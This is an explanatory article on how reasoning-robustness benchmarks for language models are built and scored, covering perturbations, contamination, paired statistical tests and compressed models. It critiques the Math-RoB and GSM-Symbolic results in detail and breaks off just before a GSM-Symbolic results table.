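# Robustness of language-model reasoning to changed instructions, changed numbers and missing information, in full-size and compressed models

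## How a reasoning-robustness test is built and scored

Large language models are programs trained to continue text, and developers commonly measure how well they reason by counting their correct answers on a fixed benchmark of problems. A reasoning-robustness test takes benchmark problems that a model can solve, alters them by some rule, and compares the answers before and after. The original is called the base problem, the altered version a variant, and the rule a perturbation. Most of these tests use mathematics because a program can check a number. Many of the base problems come from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set from American high-school competitions. Models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to do this at length without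 prompting.

Consider an invented base problem. "A bakery sells rolls in bags of 6. Nadia buys 4 bags and eats 3 rolls on the way home. How many rolls does she have left?" The answer is 4 × 6 − 3 = 21. Five perturbations give these variants:

| Perturbation | Variant | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Nadia ate 3 rolls on her way home from the bakery, where she had bought 4 bags with 6 rolls in each. How many rolls remain?" | 21 |
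| Irrelevant sentence | The base problem, with "The bakery has 12 tables by the window" after the first sentence | 21 |
| New numbers | "A bakery sells rolls in bags of 8. Nadia buys 7 bags and eats 5 rolls on the way home. How many rolls does she have left?" | 51 |
| Changed instruction | "Wherever this problem calls for subtraction, add instead", followed by the base problem | 27 |
| Deleted number | "A bakery sells rolls in bags. Nadia buys 4 bags and eats 3 rolls on the way home. How many rolls does she have left?" | A statement that the bag size is missing |

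### Three kinds of edit

Rewording and the sentence about tables leave the answer at 21, so the model should give the same answer each time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) calls this an invariance test, an idea it takes from software testing. Swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline should not change whether a classifier rates the tweet as positive, yet Google's commercial classifier failed 20.8% of such tests. An invariance test needs no answer key, but a model that wrongly answers 22 both times passes it. Mathematics benchmarks therefore score each version against the known answer. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) rewords problems while keeping every number, symbol and final answer fixed, so the expected loss of accuracy is zero.

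Changing the numbers changes the answer but not the method. The instruction to add also changes the answer, though it changes one operation in the method too (an instruction to reply in French would leave the answer at 21). Ribeiro and colleagues called the general form a directional expectation test, in which the output should change in a known way. If the output is still 21, the model has answered the base problem. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), which works with logic puzzles, requires the new puzzle to stay close to the original text, be solvable by the same principle at roughly the same difficulty, and have one solution, different from the original's. Careless renumbering easily breaks these conditions, for example by having Nadia eat 30 of her 24 rolls. A prompt like the one in *LaRA* (2026), which tells a language model to change exactly one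 number and nothing else, does not by itself prevent this.

In *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), annotators took 279 of the hardest MATH problems and wrote two variants of each, a simple one that the original method still solves and a hard one, similar in wording, that it does not. Accuracy falls on the hard variants partly because the mathematics is harder. To identify errors that came from applying a memorised method where it no longer works, the team read 20 wrong solutions. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, though these figures are rough because the samples are small.

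Deleting the bag size makes the problem unsolvable, so the model should abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying what is missing. A grader that only looks for a number cannot score abstention. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which reasoning models had more trouble than ordinary models in recognising unanswerable questions, so a model's skill on solvable problems does not show whether it will abstain when it should.

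### Accuracy, drop and relative drop

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of problems. The drop is accuracy on the base problems minus accuracy on their variants, in percentage points. The relative drop is the drop divided by the base accuracy.

Models with similar absolute drops in accuracy can have very different relative drops. On the hard variants in *MATH-Perturb* (Huang and colleagues), GPT-4o fell from 67.0% to 39.4% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.6% to 10.0%. The absolute drops are nearly equal, at 27.6 and 26.5 points, but the relative drops are 41% and 73% because the smaller model started from a much lower score. The size of a drop also depends on the baseline. The paper's abstract gives a loss of 16.49 points for o1-mini, measured from the simple variants (94.98%) to the hard ones (78.49%). Measured from the base problems (94.27%), the drop is 15.78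 points. The "drop rate" in *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) is, despite its name, calculated as an absolute drop.

### Why a drop suggests memorised patterns

Because benchmarks are public and models train on text from the public internet, a model's training data may contain benchmark problems or close copies of them. This is called contamination, and it can inflate a score. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, name it as the motive for GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that gives GSM8K problems new names and numbers. A model that works out 4 × 6 − 3 should do just as well on 7 × 8 − 5, but a model that recalls a familiar text and its answer should not. If accuracy falls although the method is the same, something about the original text was helping. Yu and colleagues attribute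 such a drop to "reliance on memorized patterns rather than systematic reasoning". The older *DS-1000* (2022), a benchmark of data-science programming, reports that the code model Codex-002 lost 3.4% on edits that kept the solution and 9.0% on edits that changed it, but takes this only as an indirect sign that the model might have memorised some problems.

*MATH-Perturb* allows a much stronger inference about whether exposure in training causes a drop in score, because it includes a control group. Of its base problems, 164 come from MATH's training set, and 115 come from its test set and serve as the control group. MetaMath-13B, an open model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the training-set problems but only 7.3% of their simple variants. It solved 5.2% of the test-set problems and 7.8% of their simple variants. Clumsy or difficult edits should have lowered scores in both groups,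 so exposure in training is by far the most likely cause of the drop. o1-mini shows no such pattern, solving 93.9% of the training-set problems and 93.3% of their simple variants.

Some benchmark builders try to prevent recall instead of diagnosing it. *MathArena* (2025) tests models on problems from newly held competitions. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) alters olympiad problems by rewording, renaming, renumbering and adding distractors, sometimes several at once. Combining changes probably prevents recall better than a single change does, but it also means a wrong answer can no longer be traced to one cause.

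### What else can cause a drop

Harder arithmetic is the most obvious alternative explanation for a drop in accuracy when a problem's numbers change. Długosz and colleagues found that the integers in GSM-Symbolic's variants are systematically larger than those in its base problems, and models calculate less reliably with large numbers. To address this, *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o to separate logical errors, such as a missing step, from calculation errors and miscopied numbers. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) instead leaves the numbers unchanged, on the grounds that new numbers alter the mathematical problem itself.

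Ambiguous wording and faulty answer extraction can lower a model's score a lot even when its reasoning hardly fails. The best example is translation, which should leave every answer unchanged. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) tested models on 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, a gap of 17.6 points. Some translations were wrong. In one German problem, for example, a discount on every second glass had become a discount on each additional glass. The program that extracted the answers also assumed English number formats, so it read a French "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. Accepting French formats raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4. The same corrections raised the English score by 2 points, leaving a gap of 1.2 points, or three questions.

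Answer extraction can distort scores even within one language. A typical grader, like the one in *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), looks first for an answer in a LaTeX box, then for the words "the answer is". If it finds neither, it takes the last number in the response. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the extraction rule for one model on GSM8K, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical outputs. Extraction failures also vary between models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern matching failed to extract 97.6% of the smallest EuroLLM model's answers on one science test but extracted every answer from the 9-billion-parameter version. A perturbation can therefore lower a model's score just by changing its answer format. *Sample More, Reflect Less* tests its grader on six cosmetic variations of every correct answer. This check is easy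 to run and worth copying, though it only covers answers that the model puts in a box. *MathArena* adds a language model as a second judge, and people inspect the disagreements.

Measured accuracy is also subject to sampling noise. With N problems and true accuracy p, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 4 percentage points for 100 problems at 80%. Results can also vary between runs on the same problems. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct twice with the same command on about 25,000 items, at the setting that should make output deterministic. The score changed on 1.3% of items, and on up to 2.8% when the hardware or serving software was different. Computers round when they add, the rounding depends on the order of addition, and these small differences can lead to a different answer. Overall accuracy changed by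 no more than 0.14 percentage points in these runs, because some items' scores rose while others fell.

### The paired table and McNemar's test

Two accuracies do not reveal which problems changed. For that one needs the answers item by item, in a two-by-two table. Here is an invented case with 40 base problems and one variant of each:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Base right** | 25 | 8 |
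| **Base wrong** | 1 | 6 |

Base accuracy is 33/40, or 82.5%, and variant accuracy is 26/40, or 65%. Churn, the share of items on which exactly one of the two runs is correct, is (8 + 1)/40, or 22.5%. Changes in opposite directions cancel in the net difference, which is (8 − 1)/40, or 17.5 points, and equals the drop in this table.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the nine items that changed, because the other 31 don't show the direction of change. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, describes the exact version. If the edit made no difference, each changed item would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The nine changes would then have 2⁹ = 512 equally likely sequences. Nine of these contain exactly one change from wrong to right and one contains none, so a split at least this lopsided towards failure has probability 10/512,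 about 0.02. Counting equally lopsided splits in the other direction doubles this to 0.039, the two-sided p-value, which is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Pairing also controls for difficulty, since each problem is compared with itself. Kübler and colleagues calculate that when accuracy is near 50% and churn near 10%, treating the two runs as independent samples overstates the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.2.

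If the four cells instead held 20, 13, 6 and 1, both accuracies and the drop would be the same, but churn would be 47.5% and the p-value 0.17. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a benchmark publishes only the two accuracies. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but GSM-Symbolic has 50 variants of each base problem. Długosz and colleagues therefore used mixed-effects models, which give each family of variants its own difficulty, and found a significant change in 8 of 20 language models.

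The same table can be used to compare a model with a compressed copy of itself, but a high p-value does not show that the two are equivalent. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines reward models, which judge which of two responses is better. Storing one of them in a 4-bit format made 60 of 2,985 decisions worse and 59 better. The test found no net loss (p = 1.00), even though 4% of the decisions had changed. Showing equivalence requires a separate test with a margin set in advance.

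### Compressed models

Compression makes a trained model smaller or cheaper to run. Quantization stores its parameters with fewer bits. For example, 8 billion parameters take 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Pruning removes parameters or whole parts of the model, and sparsity is the share of parameters set to zero. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and developers also use it to repair a model after pruning. These methods are now common, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in a largely 4-bit format.

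Compression often lowers average scores only slightly. Kübler and colleagues found that four versions of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct with 8-bit weights stayed within 0.11 points of the original across their benchmarks. A 4-bit version lost 1.7 points with 12.6% churn, and a pruned and distilled version of the base Llama-3.1 8B lost 2.6 points with 21% churn. But these scores come from unaltered benchmark problems, while people using a deployed model write in their own words, with their own numbers, and leave out information. Compression may also affect some kinds of input more than others. In *The Vulnerability Window*, quantizing the 1-billion-parameter reward model changed 12 to 13% of its decisions on a deliberately misleading subset, compared with a low single-digit percentage on easy chat. Because these are preference judgements, they don't establish how compression affects word problems,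 but they are a good reason to measure it.

Measuring how compression affects robustness takes four runs, because the full-size and compressed models must each answer both the base problems and the variants. If the full-size model scores 80% on the base problems and 70% on the variants, and the compressed model scores 79% and 62%, compression lowers the score by 1 point on the base problems and 8 points on the variants. Only the 1-point drop would normally appear in a model's documentation.

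## Math-RoB: substituted operators, substituted numbers and deleted data

In March 2025 Yu and colleagues published Math-RoB, a benchmark that changes the same problems in three ways: it alters operators, replaces digits with letters, and deletes data. Another part puts three problems into one prompt and asks the model to solve only one. All the problems come from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The team tested models current at the start of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math. They concluded that these models rely more on recall than on logical inference, but their results support a much weaker claim, largely because each altered set has at most 40 questions.

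### One problem in six forms

The paper illustrates the changes with a single algebra problem:

| Form | What the model reads | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Source | f(x) = 2x − 3, g(x) = x + 1; find g(f(5) − 1) | 7 |
| Change | f(x) = 2x + 3, g(x) = x + 1; find g(f(5) + 1) | 15 |
| Define | A rule that every minus sign stands for a plus sign, then the source problem | 15 |
| One-shot | The same rule, with the illustration that a − b means a + b, then the source problem | 15 |
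| Number | f(x) = βx + γ, g(x) = x + α; find g(f(ε) + α), where α is 1, β is 2, γ is 3 and ε is 5 | 15 |
| Delete | f(x) = 2x − 3, g(x) = x + 1; find g(_) | A statement that the input is missing |

In the original problem, f(5) = 7, subtracting 1 gives 6, and g(6) = 7. If plus signs replace the minus signs, f(5) = 13, adding 1 gives 14, and g(14) = 15.

The change form is a different problem in ordinary notation and contains no instruction. In the define form, the model must treat a minus sign as a plus, so an answer of 7 means that it did not apply the rule.

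Despite its name, the number form introduces no new values. The letters stand for 1, 2, 3 and 5, the digits of the change form, and the answer is still 15. The form therefore tests symbol binding, or keeping track of what each letter stands for. A renumbered problem, like the one in which Nadia buys 7 bags of 8 rolls, tests whether a method carries over to other values. The abstract nonetheless uses the term "value substitution". The survey by Wang and colleagues makes a different mistake when it describes the Greek letters as replacements for operators.

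The Math-RoB-Define dataset contains the define and one-shot forms. Math-RoB-Number contains the letter substitutions, Math-RoB-Delete contains the deletions, and Math-RoB-RoLo contains the three-problem prompts.

MATH supplies answers for the source questions but not for the change questions. The team produced those answers by pooling the outputs of GPT-4o, o1-mini, Kimi and DeepSeek-V3 and checking by hand that they agreed. It also tested all four models. If most of them made the same mistake and the check missed it, the mistake became the reference answer, and any model that answered correctly was marked wrong. With only 40 questions, two or three such errors would affect the scores substantially.

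### Losses of one to six questions

The paper prints percentages for six models that the team reached through their providers' interfaces. One question out of 40 is 2.5 points, so the percentages convert exactly into counts:

| Model | Source | Operators changed | Digits as Greek letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 (97.5%) | 34 (85.0%) | 33 (82.5%) |
| o1-mini | 39 (97.5%) | 38 (95.0%) | 37 (92.5%) |
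| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 (97.5%) | 37 (92.5%) | 39 (97.5%) |
| Kimi | 33 (82.5%) | 31 (77.5%) | 33 (82.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39 (97.5%) | 36 (90.0%) | 37 (92.5%) |
| Qwen-Max | 37 (92.5%) | 35 (87.5%) | 35 (87.5%) |

DeepSeek-V3's 5-point drop after the operator change is two questions. GPT-4o's drops, the largest in the table, are five questions and six.

McNemar's exact test shows how easily such losses arise by chance. The most favourable case for the paper is that a model lost some questions and gained none. The two-sided p-value for k losses without a gain is 2 × (1/2)^k:

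| Questions lost, none gained | Drop | p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 points | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 points | 0.25 |
| 5 | 12.5 points | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 15.0 points | 0.031 |

Only GPT-4o's six-question loss has a p-value below 0.05, and even that result would be weaker if the model also gained a question. GPT-4o missed one source question, so it can have gained at most one. If it did, the six-question loss was seven losses and one gain (p = 0.070), and the five-question loss was six losses and one gain (p = 0.125). Kimi missed seven source questions, so its unchanged score after the letter substitution could reflect seven losses and seven gains, meaning that 35% of its answers changed between correct and incorrect. The paper gives only totals, so it does not show which of these cases occurred.

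Six models and two edits make twelve tests, so a single p-value of 0.031 is not surprising. The usual correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 12, which gives about 0.004. A model with no gains would have to lose at least nine questions to fall below that threshold.

The exact test may be too strict. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) prefers a variant called mid-p, arguing that exact tests produce needlessly large p-values in small samples. Mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives 0.031 for five losses and 0.016 for six, so both of GPT-4o's drops would pass the uncorrected threshold. If each drop also included one gain offset by an extra loss, the values would be 0.070 and 0.039. The chi-squared version of McNemar's test is unsuitable here because it needs at least 25 changed items, according to *Comparison of ontology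 alignment systems across single matching task* (2017). On both the exact and mid-p tests, GPT-4o's operator result is so close to the threshold that one question determines whether it passes.

A set this small would also miss most real effects. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) argues that small test sets can reliably detect only large differences. Suppose a Math-RoB edit changes 5% of a model's answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. It takes at least six such changes to reach p < 0.05, and a sample of 40 questions would contain six or more only about 1.4% of the time. The true drop would have to be around 19 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. So the small drops of DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini don't establish that these models are robust, either.

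The number of problems needed to detect a drop depends on churn. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a 1987 formula for the sample size that McNemar's test requires. For a 5-point drop with 10% churn, the formula gives about 310 problems. Huang and colleagues, who also started from the MATH collection, came close with 279 variants in each of their two sets.

The drop after the operator change is harder to dismiss, because all six models did worse and their combined score fell from 226 correct answers out of 240 to 211. But the models answered the same 40 questions, so their results are not independent. Two or three changed questions that were harder than their sources, or that had a wrong official answer, could lower every model's score.

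The edited questions are quite likely harder than the source questions. The source questions are easy, since GPT-4o solved 97.5% of them but only about 76% of MATH-500 as a whole, and editing an easy problem is more likely to make it harder than easier. In one of the paper's examples, the source question is a tower of powers with 1 at the bottom, which equals 1 whatever the exponent, so it needs no calculation. When every power sign is replaced with a multiplication sign, the model has to multiply large numbers.

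### Greek letters compared with the wrong baseline

The abstract presents GPT-4o's fall from 97.5% to 82.5% as "numerical fragility". The introduction puts the drop from replacing numbers at 5%, while the results table gives 15%. The 15% is arithmetically correct, but it compares the number questions with the source questions. The team made the number questions from the change questions, which already had different operators, so the 15-point drop combines the effects of changing operators and changing numbers.

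Comparing the number questions with the change questions isolates the effect of the letters, as the paper's description of the dataset proposes. On this comparison, GPT-4o loses one question, from 34 to 33. o1-mini also loses one, Qwen-Max stays level, Qwen2.5-72B gains one, and Kimi and DeepSeek-V3 gain two each. The total across all six models rises from 211 to 214. These results don't suggest that Greek letters made the problems harder for these models, and GPT-4o had lost five of its six questions before any letter appeared. The paper's conclusion, unlike its abstract, describes the models as robust to numerical and character substitutions. That fits the counts better, though 40 questions are too few to establish either claim.

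The small models might behave differently. Yu and colleagues ran the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-8B on their own hardware and show the results for changed operators and numbers only as charts. These scores also depend on how the team searched for and selected answers. They searched over several alternative reasoning steps, had a second model rate each step, combined the solutions by five voting rules and kept whichever rule scored best. Picking the rule after seeing the scores inflates the result. If the best rule for the source questions differs from the best rule for the altered ones, it also changes the size of the drop in score between the two sets.

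### Instruction sensitivity without an instruction

According to the abstract, "auxiliary guidance" in the prompt lowers accuracy by 5.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and by 5.0% to 7.5% for the Qwen2.5 models. The introduction attributes a 12.5% drop in GPT-4o to additional instructions. These figures exactly match the operator-change results (7.5 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 5.0 for Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, 12.5 for GPT-4o). The operator-change questions contain no added instruction, so the figures don't measure sensitivity to instructions.

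Comparing the define form with the change form would measure the effect of having to apply the rule. Both forms require the same calculation and have the same answer, and they differ only in whether the model reads a plus sign or has to put one there itself. If a model solved 34 change questions and 30 define questions, applying the rule would account for a net loss of four questions. The paper shows its results for the define and one-shot forms only in charts, so readers can't calculate this difference precisely.

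The text describes how models fail on the define form. Larger models follow the rule more often, and the one-shot illustration helps. Smaller models tend to apply the rule incompletely. When told to read every power sign as a multiplication sign, they replaced one and left the others as powers. The team checked by hand whether each model had followed the instruction, but counted replacing at least one operator as following it, so these incomplete replacements passed. The opening figure shows DeepSeek-V3 replacing only one operator at a time, while the results section gives it as an example of replacing them all correctly. Both may be true on different questions, but without rates one can't say which is typical.

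*MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025), which came seven months later, provides much better evidence on this kind of rule. It takes single calculations such as 15 + 4 = 19 from the worked solutions in GSM8K and changes the arithmetic by one of nine rules. Under one rule, + means ×, so "123 + 10" equals 1,230. Other rules swap two digits, reverse the digits of every number, or add a constant to each result. A program generated the questions from random seeds, which allowed five test sets of 405 questions each, about fifty times as many as in Math-RoB's define set.

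With the rule stated in the prompt and no examples, GPT-5 scored 83.7%, Qwen2.5-72B 81.7%, GPT-4o-mini 71.4%, Qwen2.5-7B 63.5% and Qwen2.5-1.5B 43.1%. Ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer on about 20% of the questions, so a model that ignored every rule would still score about that much. Stating the rule therefore helps a great deal, but even GPT-5 got about one question in six wrong.

Models did far worse when they had to work out the rule from examples. After eight examples, GPT-5 scored 73.3% and GPT-4o-mini 40.3%. O'Brien and colleagues found that models mostly fell back on standard arithmetic when given few examples. With more examples, they increasingly tried to apply the new rule but made new kinds of errors. Scores on the five test sets in this condition were usually within a few points of each other, so gaps of ten points or more are not sampling noise. The averages mix easy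 rules with hard ones, including trigonometric substitution and conversion to another number base, so a wrong answer can come from a difficult calculation as well as from ignoring the rule.

Redefining operators can also help test for memorisation, because a remembered answer is no longer correct. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports signs of contamination on the original GSM8K in four open-weight models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, but none on a version that redefined the operators and kept the wording, format and difficulty. This is consistent with the models having memorised the original text. The evidence would be stronger if the signal persisted after a harmless edit of similar size, which would show that it doesn't disappear whenever the text changes.

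### Filling a gap does not prove memorisation

Yu and colleagues introduced a memory completion rate for the delete questions, which is the share of questions on which a model supplies the missing information in its first response. The rate was 18% for Kimi, 50% for GPT-4o, 53% for DeepSeek-V3, 56% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 68% for Qwen2.5-7B and 74% for Skywork-8B. They interpret a high rate as a sign that the model retrieves memorised text.

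The six percentages don't all fit a total of 40 questions, since 56% would be 22.4 questions and 74% would be 29.6. The only total up to 40 that fits them all is 34, which gives 6, 17, 18, 19, 23 and 25 completions. The team writes that deletion made only "some of the questions" unsolvable or incomplete, so perhaps it left out six that remained solvable, but it doesn't explain the difference.

If 34 is right, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are one question apart, which is too small a difference to rank them. Kimi does seem to have filled fewer gaps than GPT-4o on these questions, 6 against 17. In the least favourable case, where the two models filled gaps in entirely different questions, p = 0.035. If Kimi's six were all among GPT-4o's 17, p is 0.001. The difference between Kimi and Skywork-8B, which filled 25 gaps, is clearer still, with p about 0.001 even in the least favourable case.

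The definition of the rate does not separate responses that silently fill a gap from those that state their assumption. In one published example, the question asks for the "modulo _ remainder" of the sum of the numbers from 1 to 12, which is 78. One response used 7 without saying so and answered 1. Another noted that the problem gives no modulus, assumed 10 as the most common choice, and answered 8. Both supply a missing value, but the difference matters to a user because the second response reveals the gap and lets the user correct the assumption. Tests designed for unsolvable problems avoid this difficulty by scoring whether the model abstains.

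The example also shows why a filled gap is weak evidence of memory. At most one of the values 7 and 10 can be the original modulus, so at least one response did not restore the original text. A model given Nadia's problem without the bag size might assume 12 rolls per bag, because a dozen is a common number of rolls. The model should mention the gap, but only a value of 6 would suggest that it had seen the problem before. The memory completion rate counts any value, and a model may fill a visible blank because school worksheets use blanks to show where an answer goes.

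In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models restore the original text of MATH-500 itself by giving them the first part of each problem and comparing their continuations with the real ending. Given the first 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. Neither model restored any of the newer problems in LiveMathBench's May 2025 version. When one prompt ended at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completed the question word for word, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and solved it. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question, about divisors.

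These results can be compared with the completion rates because the models are related. Math-RoB's Qwen2.5-7B is the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Skywork-8B is based on Llama-3.1-8B, as its full name, Skywork-O1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B, indicates. Skywork-8B filled slightly more gaps than the Qwen model (25 against 23, if there were 34 questions), although its base could restore hardly any of MATH-500. If gap filling measured memorisation, one would expect Qwen to be well ahead. The comparison is evidence against the team's interpretation, but it isn't conclusive, because Skywork-8B's later training may have included MATH problems.

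Even an exact restoration is weaker evidence that a model has seen a problem when only a few words are missing. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, repeated the continuation test on seven open-weight models. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct closely matched the real ending in 31.5% of cases when at most 8 words were missing and in 5.5% when at least 25 were missing. The first part of a problem often determines its last few words. Anand also used problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American competition, which most or all of the models could not have seen. With 60% of the text, no model restored any ending exactly, which supports the method behind Wu and colleagues' 54.6%. With 80% of the text, the models restored 8.6% of endings exactly, and 6.2% on the 2026 problems alone, which are newer than all seven models.

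The deletions in Math-RoB's published examples are even shorter, removing a single number or expression and leaving most of the problem intact. A model could guess some of these. A convincing version of the test would record which value the model supplies, count only exact restorations, and repeat the deletions on problems newer than the model. It would also compare models from different families, because a gap they all fill the same way is probably predictable. When Anand discounted matches that other families also came close to, 11.4% of MATH-500 problems still stood out for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with at most 1.6% for each of the five models outside its family.

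A model that can't restore a problem's missing text may still have seen the problem in training. In Anand's audit, two DeepSeek-R1 models distilled onto Qwen2.5-Math bases showed almost no recall, although Wu and colleagues had found a great deal in the larger model's base. Later training may remove a model's ability to recite a problem while leaving the advantage of having seen it.

### Three problems in one prompt

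For Math-RoB-RoLo, the team joined problems from MATH-500 in threes, labelled them q1, q2 and q3, and told the model to answer only one. They also tested the same problems alone for comparison. The percentages are consistent with about 167 problems per position, so one problem changes the score by 0.6 points, much less than in the sets of 40. The table gives accuracy on the problems alone, then within the three-problem prompt. For the locally run models, it uses the results with Math-Shepherd, one of the team's two step-rating models.

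| Model | Answer only q1 | Answer only q2 | Answer only q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.0% → 82.6% | 88.6% → 88.0% | 89.2% → 89.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.6% → 73.7% | 77.2% → 70.7% | 73.5% → 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8% → 75.4% | 83.2% → 77.8% | 81.9% → 72.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 80.2% → 73.1% | 79.0% → 36.5% | 78.3% → 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.0% → 67.7% | 79.0% → 62.3% | 80.7% → 32.5% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss on q3 is 80 problems out of 166, far too many for chance. Skywork-8B's loss on q2 is 71 out of 167. With the other step-rating model, the same two collapses appear at 36.1% and 46.1%. Yu and colleagues explain the q3 result by Qwen2.5-1.5B's habit of trying to solve all three problems, which their scoring counts as wrong. That is a real failure for anyone who needs one answer, but it is mainly a failure to follow an instruction. The model may well have solved q3 correctly on the way.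 (Both models were trained at their small size, so the result says nothing directly about compressed copies of larger models.)

The team's summary, that models favour earlier questions, does not fit the table. DeepSeek-V3 lost the most accuracy on q1 and none on q3. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on q3 than it had without the other problems. Skywork-8B failed in the middle position. The abstract supports the claim with GPT-4o's fall from 75.8% to 72.8%, but those numbers are averages over all three positions. They show that GPT-4o loses about 3 points when other problems are present, not that it favours any position. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* finds that open-weight models lose accuracy as they solve several problems in sequence, but that is a different task.

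A cleaner test for position bias keeps the content fixed and moves only the relevant piece. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) did this with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions. The study placed the correct option at A for every question, then at B, C and D, and took the difference between the best and worst of the four accuracies. When the small Qwen3-1.7B answered directly, the gap was 15.3 points. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised it to 56.9, while asking the model to think step by step instead lowered it to 5.1. For the much larger Qwen3-235B, the same request cut the gap from 12.1 points to 2.7.

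Li and colleagues found that models in thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of thought before answering, show almost no position bias. The evidence comes from two models from one developer, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and from charts that don't print the size of the gaps. DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of only 1.5 points in ordinary mode when asked to think step by step, so most of the evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3.2. A second experiment with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, also supports the finding, though gaps in ordinary mode were already small there (2.1 points in English for both DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2). A large model without thinking mode can still show strong position bias on some tests. Even when asked to reason step by step, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points on the English exam and 20.8 points on the Chinese one.

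Other 2026 results suggest that reasoning helps less when a task has no single correct position. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated how strongly the order of two economic options sways four models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Asking for a chain of thought made the estimated effect larger in all four. In Llama 3.1 it rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and in Qwen 3 it also changed direction. These were ordinary models prompted to reason, not models in thinking mode. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions and recorded where they put the correct answer. Reasoning versions were somewhat less biased than their ordinary counterparts, but DeepSeek-Reasoner still had a relatively strong bias.

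A model that works through an exam question can check each option against its own result, regardless of the option's position. It can't do this when it chooses between acceptable options or decides where to place an answer, which may be why order still matters in those cases. Math-RoB's prompts are like the exam in this respect, because the label q3 specifies which problem to solve, so it is plausible that models in thinking mode would cope with them. However, neither of Li and colleagues' experiments includes the instruction that Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to follow, which was to solve one problem and leave the others alone.

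## GSM-Symbolic: the same problem with new names and numbers

Math-RoB has no questions that change only the numbers in a familiar problem. *GSM-Symbolic*, a study mainly by Apple researchers, made this kind of change well known. It appeared in October 2024, five months before Math-RoB. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from the GSM8K test set into templates, generated 50 variants of each and gave the 5,000 questions to 25 models. Most models scored lower on the variants than on the originals. The researchers inferred that language models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. In 2026, Długosz and colleagues re-ran 20 of the models and found much weaker evidence that any single model's score dropped, as well as a simpler explanation for part of the drop.

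### From one problem to fifty

A template is a problem with variables in place of its names and numbers. Here is one of them in shortened form:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Text | {name} gets out toys for her {relative}: {x} building blocks, {y} stuffed animals and {z} stacking rings. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to {t}. How many balls came in the tube? |
| Answer | t − (x + y + z) |
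| Condition | t is larger than x + y + z |
| One variant | Valeria, nephew, 71, 47, 30 and 238, so the answer is 238 − 148 = 90 |

Each template's answer is a formula, so the correct answer to every variant can be calculated. This is much safer than pooling the tested models' answers, as Math-RoB did. The team used a program to confirm that each template gave the original answer when filled with the original values. They also read ten random variants per template, and later reviewed every question that fewer than two models had solved.

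The variants form 50 sets of 100 questions, with one version of each problem in every set. Each model therefore has 50 scores on the variants and a single score on the 100 originals. These are some of the results:

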